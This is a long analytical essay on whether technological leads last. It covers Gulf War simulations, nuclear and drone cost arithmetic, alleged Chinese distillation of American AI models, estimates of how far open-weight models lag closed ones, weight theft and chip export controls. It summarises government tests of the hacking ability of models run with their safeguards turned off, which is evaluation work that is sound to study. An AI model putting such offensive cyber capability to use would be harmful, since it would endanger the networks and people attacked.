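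Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes allowed the new weapons to be so effective. At the Battle of 73 Easting, the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away and could not stop a shell. Iraqi observation posts sent no warning, and many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and run for the shelters. One American unit with 21 vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi vehicles in about 40 minutes.

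Military researchers had simulated this battle minute by minute on a computer. Biddle used the simulation to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had corrected their mistakes, or if the Americans had lacked some of their advantages.

| What changed in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis dug their tanks in properly but still had no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis had warning but stayed behind the sand heaps | About 2 |
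| Iraqis corrected both mistakes | Almost 50 |
| Americans had no thermal sights; Iraqis made both mistakes | 16 |
| Americans had no thermal sights; Iraqis had warning but stayed behind the sand heaps | 39 |
| Americans had neither thermal sights nor control of the air; Iraqis made both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans advanced in a straggling formation; Iraqis made both mistakes | More than 25 |

*Results from Biddle. The attacking force had 68 armoured vehicles.*

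A tank that sits below ground level stays hidden until its own crew sees a target, so even a thermal sight that works through a sandstorm can't detect it until the attackers are close enough for both sides to shoot. When both Iraqi mistakes were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite keeping all their technology. Correcting only one of the mistakes barely helped the Iraqis.

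Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between armies that handle their forces well and armies that do not, but makes much less difference between two skilled armies. This matters for weakly governed states because an army can buy modern tanks without learning to dig them in or pass on a warning. A study by RAND, a research organisation, describes similar failings, including rigid command, unsuitable tactics and poor training, as common in the developing world.

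The simulation covers only one battle. It also assumes that the Iraqis fought as well as Americans in every respect except the two mistakes, according to *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997), a reply to critics. The "almost 50" is therefore what American-quality troops might have achieved with Iraqi equipment, and Iraq could not have reached that standard just by digging better fighting positions.

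One of those critics, Daryl Press, argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to win. At Burqan, for instance, lightly equipped marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that defending is easier than attacking prepared positions, and that Press had explained the one-sided victory but not the extraordinarily low casualties, which were the puzzle. That is a fair defence of his article, but Press's question is more useful for judging whether a lead wins wars. Neither man doubts that the coalition would have beaten the Iraqi army as it was.

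The Gulf War is good evidence that a rich country with a long lead and well-trained forces can crush a badly run army. It is much weaker evidence for the argument in *Situational Awareness*, because the essay focuses mainly on the threat from China, and China's forces may not make Iraq's mistakes.

### What an innovation costs and what an army must change

Biddle's argument is about armies that already have their weapons. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, uses the money and organisational change that a new way of fighting requires to predict which states will adopt it. Expensive innovations spread mainly to states that can pay for them. Innovations that require new kinds of recruits, training and command spread slowly even among rich states, because money does not make officers give up the methods that earned them their rank.

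A new rifle is cheap, and soldiers can learn to use it without disrupting the army much, so almost every state gets it. Aircraft carriers are expensive, and their crews, pilots and escorts must practise together for years. Few navies have ever used them well. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but a government can give them to a small special force and leave the rest of its army unchanged. This helps explain how North Korea could build them with one strong programme.

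Horowitz also writes that states that cannot adopt an innovation may look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or turn neutral. Rivals that fail to copy a leading country's weapons may therefore still make those weapons less useful.

### Weapons that need not be better

A fighter pilot in an inferior aircraft may be shot down before seeing the enemy, but an inferior nuclear warhead still destroys much of a city if it reaches its target. Even a small, crude nuclear arsenal can therefore deter a country with a far better one.

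North Korea probably has several dozen warheads. The United States has several thousand, and much better missiles, submarines and bombers to deliver them. It could destroy North Korea many times over, but a president thinking about an attack has to consider the chance that even one North Korean warhead would reach Seoul, Tokyo or Los Angeles.

The arithmetic favours the weaker side. Suppose the attacker can destroy or intercept each warhead with probability *p*, and that its success against one warhead does not affect its chances against the others. The probability that at least one of *n* warheads gets through is then

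1 − *p*ⁿ.

If North Korea had 50 warheads and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one got through. If the attacker's chance of stopping each warhead rose to 99 per cent, the chance of at least one getting through would still be about 40 per cent. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

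No defence against a large missile campaign has come near that standard. In June 2025 Iran launched 574 medium-range ballistic missiles at Israel, and about 57 hit populated areas, according to *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025), published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close ties with Israel. Israel could endure one missile in ten getting through because the warheads were conventional.

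Situational Awareness argues that superhuman AI would change this. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. To show what better technology can do, the essay cites the interception of 99 per cent of an earlier Iranian attack on Israel. By the calculation above, that rate would be far too low against 50 nuclear warheads. The essay's argument about finding weapons before launch is stronger. If one new sensor exposed every launcher at once, the attacker's chances against each warhead would no longer be independent, and the whole arsenal might fail together. Nobody has tested this, and a threatened government could build more warheads or hide them in new ways. But a nuclear arsenal remains a threshold weapon only while the leading country cannot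 disarm its owner.

It is also hard to tell how much North Korea's bomb has added to its safety. The United States had already gone five decades after the Korean War without invading when North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul and its alliance with China made war unattractive even then. Iraq, Libya and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and American forces attacked all three. This is consistent with the view that the bomb protects its owner, but none of those countries could threaten a city the way North Korea threatens Seoul, and none had an ally like China.

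Nuclear weapons have not helped North Korea conquer South Korea or catch up with it. The South is vastly richer, and its conventional forces are far more modern. A threshold weapon can keep a weak government in place without making it a serious competitor in anything else.

### Cheap weapons and expensive defences

Drones threaten a rich country's lead in a different way, because they need only cost less than the weapons that stop them. If an attacking drone costs *a* and stopping it costs *d*, a defender can afford to stop every drone the attacker can afford to buy only if

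defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget ≥ *d* ÷ *a*.

An Iranian Shahed costs about $20,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. The newest Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and American forces normally fire at least two at each target (Oman Observer, *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US*). A defender who fired two Patriots at each Shahed would therefore spend 390 times as much as the attacker, and even the United States does not outspend Iran by that much.

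Factory capacity can limit the supply of weapons more than money does. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States had 2,330 of these interceptors before the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, made about 600 in 2025, so replacing those fired would take around two years at that rate. America's partners in the Gulf had fewer to begin with. Fox News reported a JINSA estimate that Bahrain may have used as much as 87 per cent of its Patriot missiles.

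These figures make the defenders' position look worse than it was, since they fired many of the interceptors at ballistic missiles, which cost far more than drones. For the war of June 2025, JINSA's *Burn Rate* estimates that Iran's missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion, and the American and Israeli interceptors about $1.5 billion. The range is wide because outsiders know little about Iranian prices. Even at the low end, the interceptors cost only about 1.4 times as much as the missiles, far below 390 to 1, and Iran spent over $18 million for each hit on a populated area.

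The cost of interception did not decide the fighting in 2026 either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, found that Iranian launches fell rapidly after the first four days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that the United States switched to much cheaper short-range bombs and missiles around the same time. American and Israeli attacks on the launchers probably explain much of the fall. Destroying a launcher is cheaper than shooting down everything it would have fired, but it requires aircraft that can operate over enemy territory, so the richer side's traditional lead in air power still mattered. Some Iranian attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* concludes that they did not reduce American and allied operations.

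A weaker state can lose most of the exchanges in its own war and still leave the leading country less ready to fight a stronger rival such as China. This may hurt the leading country more than its losses in the war itself. Early in the Iran war, CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* judged that the United States would not run out of any munition, but that it was using weapons it might need in Ukraine or the western Pacific. The US Patriot stock later fell below 1,000.

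Defenders can also develop cheap weapons. Ukraine, which has faced Shaheds since 2022, developed interceptor drones that cost about $1,000 each, which shifts the cost advantage to the defender when the attacking drone costs $20,000. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the United States and its allies asked Ukraine for help after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days.

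Russia has since turned to faster, jet-powered drones. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), these lack the earlier drones' main advantage, their low price, but they will also cost Ukraine more to stop. Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (2026) puts the cost of bringing one down at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on what the defender fires. So drones may not stay cheap once defences improve, and money and engineering could matter more again.

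According to a Hoover Institution essay, the military historian Trevor Dupuy thought that enemies usually find a counter to a new technology faster and more cheaply than its inventors developed it. The drone war fits his view, but the counter came from Ukraine, which had years of practice and no alternative, rather than from the richest country. The United States had the money but still was not mass-producing its own copy of the Shahed by the summer of 2026, according to CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*.

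The Carnegie Endowment argues that the methods Ukraine has pioneered amount to a revolution in military affairs. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, disputes this, arguing that small drones have neither made conventional forces obsolete nor changed the strategic outcome of a war. Carnegie is more convincing about the battlefield, given how quickly the Pentagon sought Ukrainian help. But no weakly governed state has yet used drones to defeat a much richer country. Iran and Russia make their own drones, so they are a poor guide to what a government that has to import them could do.

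### Which leads are worth having

A wealthy country can usually outcompete a weaker one in technologies where each improvement makes older versions much less useful and where using them well takes years of training. Examples include stealth aircraft, quiet submarines and the combined air and ground forces of the 1991 Gulf War. The lead helps most against badly run armies, which can buy some of the equipment but keep making mistakes that the better-equipped side can exploit, and helps less against a poorer country whose forces are well trained.

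Wealth helps much less against a weapon that does not go out of date and that a small, protected organisation can build and keep. The leading country may delay such a weapon for years, as export controls and sanctions probably delayed several nuclear programmes. Once the weapon works and can survive a first strike, having a better one does little to remove the threat. Against cheap drones, wealth helps a country that has already invested in cheap defences and the factories to make them. A country that starts after the shooting begins may run short of interceptors while it still has plenty of money.

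AI could fall into more than one of these categories. *Situational Awareness* mostly treats it as a technology in which the better version wins, perhaps with a lead of only months. But it also warns that North Korea could steal a powerful AI system and use it to develop biological weapons. An older model might be good enough for a state that wanted to make a single dangerous pathogen, even if it were nearly useless for designing better weapons than America's.

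## How AI models are copied, published and stolen

A government can run an AI model without training one if it has suitable chips and a copy of the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up most of a trained model, stored in a file that can take up several terabytes. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

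A competitor can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. A thief can take the weights or the trade secrets used to make them.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What is still missing | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills and habits | The weights, and anything the model will not show its users | A good model of its own, engineers, computing power, and access to the original |
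| Published weights | The whole model | The training data and methods, and any later version | Chips, and people who can run the model |
| Stolen weights | The whole model, perhaps one the developer never meant to release | The training data and methods | Capable spies or an insider, then chips and people who can run the model |
| Stolen trade secrets | Designs, code or methods | A working model | Engineers and computing power good enough to use them |

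A state with few engineers can use published weights. It could also run a stolen model if somebody gave it the file, but it could not distil a model.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, engineers send it a large number of questions and record the answers, including any reasoning that the model writes out on the way. They then train their own model, the "student", to give similar answers. In the simplest version they adjust the student's weights to make

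−(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

as small as possible. Here *xᵢ* is one of *N* questions, *yᵢ* is the original model's answer, and *q* is the probability that the student would give the same answer. The sum shrinks as the student becomes more likely to answer as the original did.

The student model has its own weights and learns only what the answers contain. If a company's public model refuses to help with hacking, for example, a student trained on its answers will learn little about hacking. The answers also reveal little about how the company trained the model, so the copier does not learn how to build the next one from distillation alone.

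Developers routinely use the technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model after the competitor has forbidden it.

### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the same accusation in a White House memo, which Lawfare quotes as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to a headline in PC Gamer.

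The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, and the Washington think tank SCSP compiled them in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators connected with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company has verified these counts, and they cover different periods.

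The Alibaba campaign allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Together the accounts would have averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each would have averaged only about 26, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic therefore had to recognise the campaign from what the accounts had in common, which is more error-prone than catching one account that sends millions of questions. American companies also restrict access from China, so people there use resellers that hide where a request comes from. SCSP points out that using such a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling a model.

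NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published in September, makes a fuller accusation. The three American security agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it has made development much faster and cheaper. They also consider DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the extracted data.

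Moonshot has replied in the most detail. It released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026, and within a week Kratsios accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with companies, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy, according to a Chinese newspaper report (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). He credited three techniques that Moonshot had developed itself, including a new way of adjusting the weights during training and a more efficient way of handling long texts. The Chinese government also rejected the charge and said that the country's AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

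The same Chinese report describes a criticism of K3 from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball thinks distillation could not have produced K3's performance, but he also thinks open-weight models reduce what the leading companies can earn from their research. His first point is somewhat more credible because he works for a competitor.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. American developers are in an awkward position on copyright because writers, artists and media companies are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. How much a copier learns from distillation doesn't depend on whether the courts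 consider it theft.

### Dates that do not fit

The advisory names the models that each company allegedly distilled, but much of the list for DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after R1, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the end of September.

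DeepSeek updated both models later, so the agencies may have meant the whole V3 series, including V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2. If so, the campaign continued past mid-2025, and most of the listed models played no part in the R1 that surprised the world in January. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 model to help build R1. That model existed early enough, but it is not on the agencies' list.

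The list for Moonshot also looks careless. Its 18 entries include a model that OpenAI had published for anyone to use, and one Google image model appears twice, once under its nickname. The companies may still have distilled American models, but these flaws suggest that the agencies listed the models the companies had used without establishing which answers were used to train which Chinese model.

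Moonshot's best-known rebuttal has a similar weakness. Randy Xian, an employee, joked that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But *Pentest Tests*, a security tester's log of results (raesene, 2026), lists Fable 5 as added on 10 June, about five weeks before K3. Developers can also add distilled answers near the end of training, when a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text is taught to reason through problems or carry out long tasks. Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but Moonshot still had plenty of time to use some.

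### How much does distillation explain?

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do this, and they have no reason to publish what they find. Glitz and Meyersson could estimate the value of East German espionage because they had the Stasi's index and 16 industries to compare, whereas outsiders studying AI have no index, only a few companies to compare, and disputed counts.

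SCSP accepts that China's own engineering has produced real gains, and acknowledges that test scores cannot separate those gains from the ones due to distillation. A company with better engineers will probably get more out of each distilled answer, and would also have improved faster without distillation.

Anthropic's counts do not settle the matter either, because the companies with more exchanges did not always make better models. DeepSeek has by far the smallest count, yet R1 brought Chinese models closer to American ones than they had been before. Alibaba has more than eight times Moonshot's count, but Moonshot made K3. The comparison is rough, since the companies may have used other American models more heavily, and a few well-chosen questions may teach more than millions of routine ones, just as a few top-grade reports produced most of the benefit of East German spying.

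The volume of text is also small compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train large models. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 7 billion tokens. Distilled answers could still matter a lot, because a student model can learn a method of working from relatively few good examples.

The Decoder saw K3's uneven results as support for the accusation. K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking, as one might expect if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. But Moonshot may simply have cared more about programming than hacking, and within three months its next model was much better at hacking. Kratsios also alleges that Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips whose export the United States restricts, and better chips would have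 improved K3 with or without Claude's answers.

The answer determines how well a leading company could protect its lead by blocking distillation. Kratsios argued in April that companies that rely on distillation will struggle as detection improves. In the simple growth model, blocking distillation would reduce *c*, the follower's rate of learning, and leave the follower further behind. But if Ball is right about K3, *c* would hardly change.

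The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also spoil the work of honest customers suspected by mistake. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by the government's own promises in April, which were largely to share information and help companies coordinate.

### How far behind the copiers are

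Analysts can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by picking a score on some test and counting the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

Epoch AI mostly uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score combined from many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills itself and published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, draws on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

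| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, understanding photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
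| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

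Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the comparison between countries largely overlaps with the comparison between kinds of model. Counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changed the forum post's results for the period since July 2024.

These lags are much shorter than those for weapons. Poorer states typically adopted a new weapon about five years after richer ones, and China's J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22. But AI improves so fast that a few months can make a large difference in ability. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 at eight ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that advance, so the lag looks twice as long judged by OpenAI's progress.

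It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. SCSP describes "rapid convergence", but on its own chart the difference between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The forum post also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. In hacking, however, the British institute found that the gap was narrower in mid-2026 than in 2025. The evidence supports little more than the claim that the followers have neither caught up nor fallen far behind since early 2025.

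### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 shows how much the size of the gap depends on the test. SCSP gives it an ECI of 158, five points below Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5, released less than three months before K3, also scored 158. Epoch revises its scores as it adds tests, so the match is approximate, but K3 was fairly close to the best American models in general ability.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British institute and its American counterpart ran together in July 2026. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it for none.

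The institutes also gave K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. It still did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking until then.

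For these tests the institutes turned off the safeguards that American companies put on their public models. The results therefore compare the models' underlying abilities, which ordinary customers cannot fully use in the American ones. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

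Moonshot released a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. It told reporters that it had cut hacking data first (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The British institute then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and that neither model completed the hardest network (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). An open-weight model therefore matched a leading closed one at hacking within about five months, whatever data Moonshot had removed.

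Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability that spring, and in July the institute did not yet know whether open-weight models would be able to follow. Based on this result, it now thinks the gap between closed and open-weight models has "broadly held". Open-weight models have improved about as fast as closed ones, so the models anyone can download have become considerably more dangerous.

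### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of open-weight models' lag differ most between public and private tests. The models appear four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Once a test's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, or developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. According to the forum post, the gap in real work is probably larger still, because the big American companies get more feedback from paying customers and depend less on test scores.

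Two problems with the private tests could make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Testers usually run Chinese models through other companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes work slightly worse than the developer's own. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics tests and has access to most of its problems, which may have helped its models. The true lag may be somewhat less than eight to ten months, but public tests probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models by more than these errors understate them.

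Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI gives the example of two American models that seemed equally good at hacking until harder tests showed that one was much better. An analyst who relied on the older tests could wrongly conclude that a follower had caught up.

The best closed models gained only about one ECI point a month between August 2025 and April 2026, so a two-point error in one model's score could change its estimated lag by about two months. Epoch's margin of error for a single model is often several points on either side. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

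Finally, the method counts only gaps that followers have already closed. If an American company made a breakthrough tomorrow that nobody could copy for two years, the estimated lag would not change until a follower matched it. The estimates also cover mainly models that companies have released, so they miss any lead a company has in its laboratory. The estimates are therefore only a rough guide to how quickly followers will catch up with the next American model.

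By these estimates, the best open-weight models are roughly four to ten months behind the best closed ones. The lower figures apply to familiar kinds of test, and the higher ones are probably more accurate for new problems.

### Stolen weights and secrets

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without waiting for a competitor to catch up. These may include abilities the company chose to withhold, and the thief can run the model without the company's monitoring.

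The best-known scheme for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from a 2024 RAND report. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains the scheme's five security levels. The lowest should stop amateur hackers, and the highest should stop the world's best espionage organisations, which can employ more than a thousand people and spend years combining hacking, recruited employees and tampered equipment. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that only a project important enough to be a top target for such an organisation would need the highest level.

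A company can protect its model with defences like those used in secret government work. It can keep the most sensitive computers off the internet, check where its hardware comes from, limit who can read the weights, require two people to approve risky actions and watch for unusual behaviour by its own staff. Nevo thinks most employees could work normally under these rules, because few of them need direct access to the weights. But a company also wants to sell its model, and Nevo said in 2025 that nobody knew how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract its secrets.

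Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its protection against criminals and most other thieves, but it did not claim it could stop a state that had specifically targeted it. A determined Chinese operation might therefore have succeeded at that time, even though Anthropic was one of the more security-conscious companies. Security may have improved since then, but spies have also had more time and a stronger motive.

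Few thefts are publicly known. According to Axios, the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Ding was accused of taking files about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models, not the weights of a model. According to Security Management, Anthropic was investigating claims in April 2026 that unauthorised people had gained access to its restricted Mythos model. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, because the company can cut off the user. The clearest case of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA model, which somebody posted online in 2023, but Meta had begun sharing it with approved outside researchers about a week earlier.

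This list is short, but that is not very reassuring. An intelligence service that stole a model would keep quiet, and the victim might never notice because the original file would still be there.

Stolen weights lose value quickly. If open-weight models are four to ten months behind, a thief who takes today's best released model gets capabilities that will probably be free within a year. A stolen model is worth more if the developer never intended to release it, or if the thief can use the extra months to build a better one. China's companies could do that, but a government without AI researchers would have little advantage left once open-weight models caught up.

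Trade secrets may stay useful longer, because a method can improve every later model. But like stolen aircraft designs, they mainly help organisations that could nearly have worked them out themselves.

### From the leader to everyone in two steps

Weakly governed states do not have to distil or steal anything themselves. A capable follower first catches up with an American model, through its own research, distillation or both, and then publishes the weights. Any government can then download the result. The total delay is simply

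follower's lag + time before publication.

For K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, the first part was about four months and the second about one. Publication can be even quicker. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within two weeks of the model's launch, and TechInformed confirms that the company later released them for others to run on their own computers. The weights are 2.8 trillion learned numbers. At one byte each, they would take about six hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

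This is why evidence about China matters for much weaker states. How good a model they can obtain now depends on China's ability to copy American technology, the *c* in the growth model, rather than on their own. Mali could not have built K3, but it can download the same file as Germany. To use the file, it still needs enough chips to run a model of that size.

The Khan network similarly passed copies of European centrifuges on to Libya, but Libya's technicians still had to assemble them and keep them running. A published model is a finished product that can also help users install it, and it can't be seized from a ship.

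A company that finds criminals using its closed model can close their accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a company permanently loses all these options once the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Moonshot could at most leave out dangerous material before publishing, and the tests of K3.1 Pro suggest that this is hard to do well enough.

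The second step depends on companies that could change their minds. Huang says Moonshot will keep publishing its models. Open weights attract businesses that want to adapt a model or keep their data in-house, but they also let other firms compete with Moonshot in selling access to its models, which is how it earns most of its revenue. Alibaba already keeps some of its better models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to Epoch AI. American companies also publish models, but usually weaker ones. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that scored about nine ECI points below GPT-5, which it launched two days later and kept closed.

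If the Chinese companies stopped publishing models and nobody replaced them, every model already released would remain available. But states that relied on those models would fall behind as fast as the frontier advanced, unless they could improve them on their own.

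## Selling, smuggling and withholding AI chips

The United States can refuse to sell advanced AI chips or stop a shipment because every chip has to be made, shipped and installed, and there are few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The United States has no such control over published model weights, which another government can download in an afternoon.

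AI also needs chips in large numbers, first to train a model and then to answer its users. Roughly,

chips needed = chips for training + (chips per user × number of users).

Copying a model removes the first term but not the second.

### What it takes to run a copied model

At one byte each, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2,800 gigabytes. The chips have to keep all of them in fast memory while the model runs. An Nvidia H200, a powerful chip from the generation before the current ones, has 141 gigabytes, so the smallest number of H200s that could hold K3 is

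2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a server usually holds eight chips, so a practical installation would have three servers, or 24 chips. At roughly $40,000 a chip, including a share of the server's cost, this would come to a little under $1 million. Almost any government could afford that, and the servers would fit in a van.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three servers together generate 5,000 tokens a second and each user needs 50. The installation could then serve 100 users at a time. A government that wanted 100,000 copies of the model working at once, for example on hacking or weapons research, would need a thousand such installations, with 24,000 chips costing nearly $1 billion. It would get a thousand times as much work from the same file as a government with one installation.

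Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a weak state from running a few copies of a dangerous model. They are better suited to limiting how many copies a rival runs and to preventing it from training the next model itself.

### Buying and renting

The simplest way to get AI chips is to buy them with American permission, and autocracies can get a great deal of compute this way. The richest buyers are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirati and Saudi governments are unaccountable, but they have far more money and administrative capacity than those of Mali or Libya.

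China's access to American chips has changed repeatedly. The United States first restricted sales in October 2022, and Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider H200 exports case by case instead of refusing them by default. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. Chinese buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

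The United States approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then told investors in November that it was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason, but China had already restricted imports to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

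The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier, or the count may be too high. Either way, by late 2026 the Chinese government was blocking some chips that the American government was willing to let companies sell.

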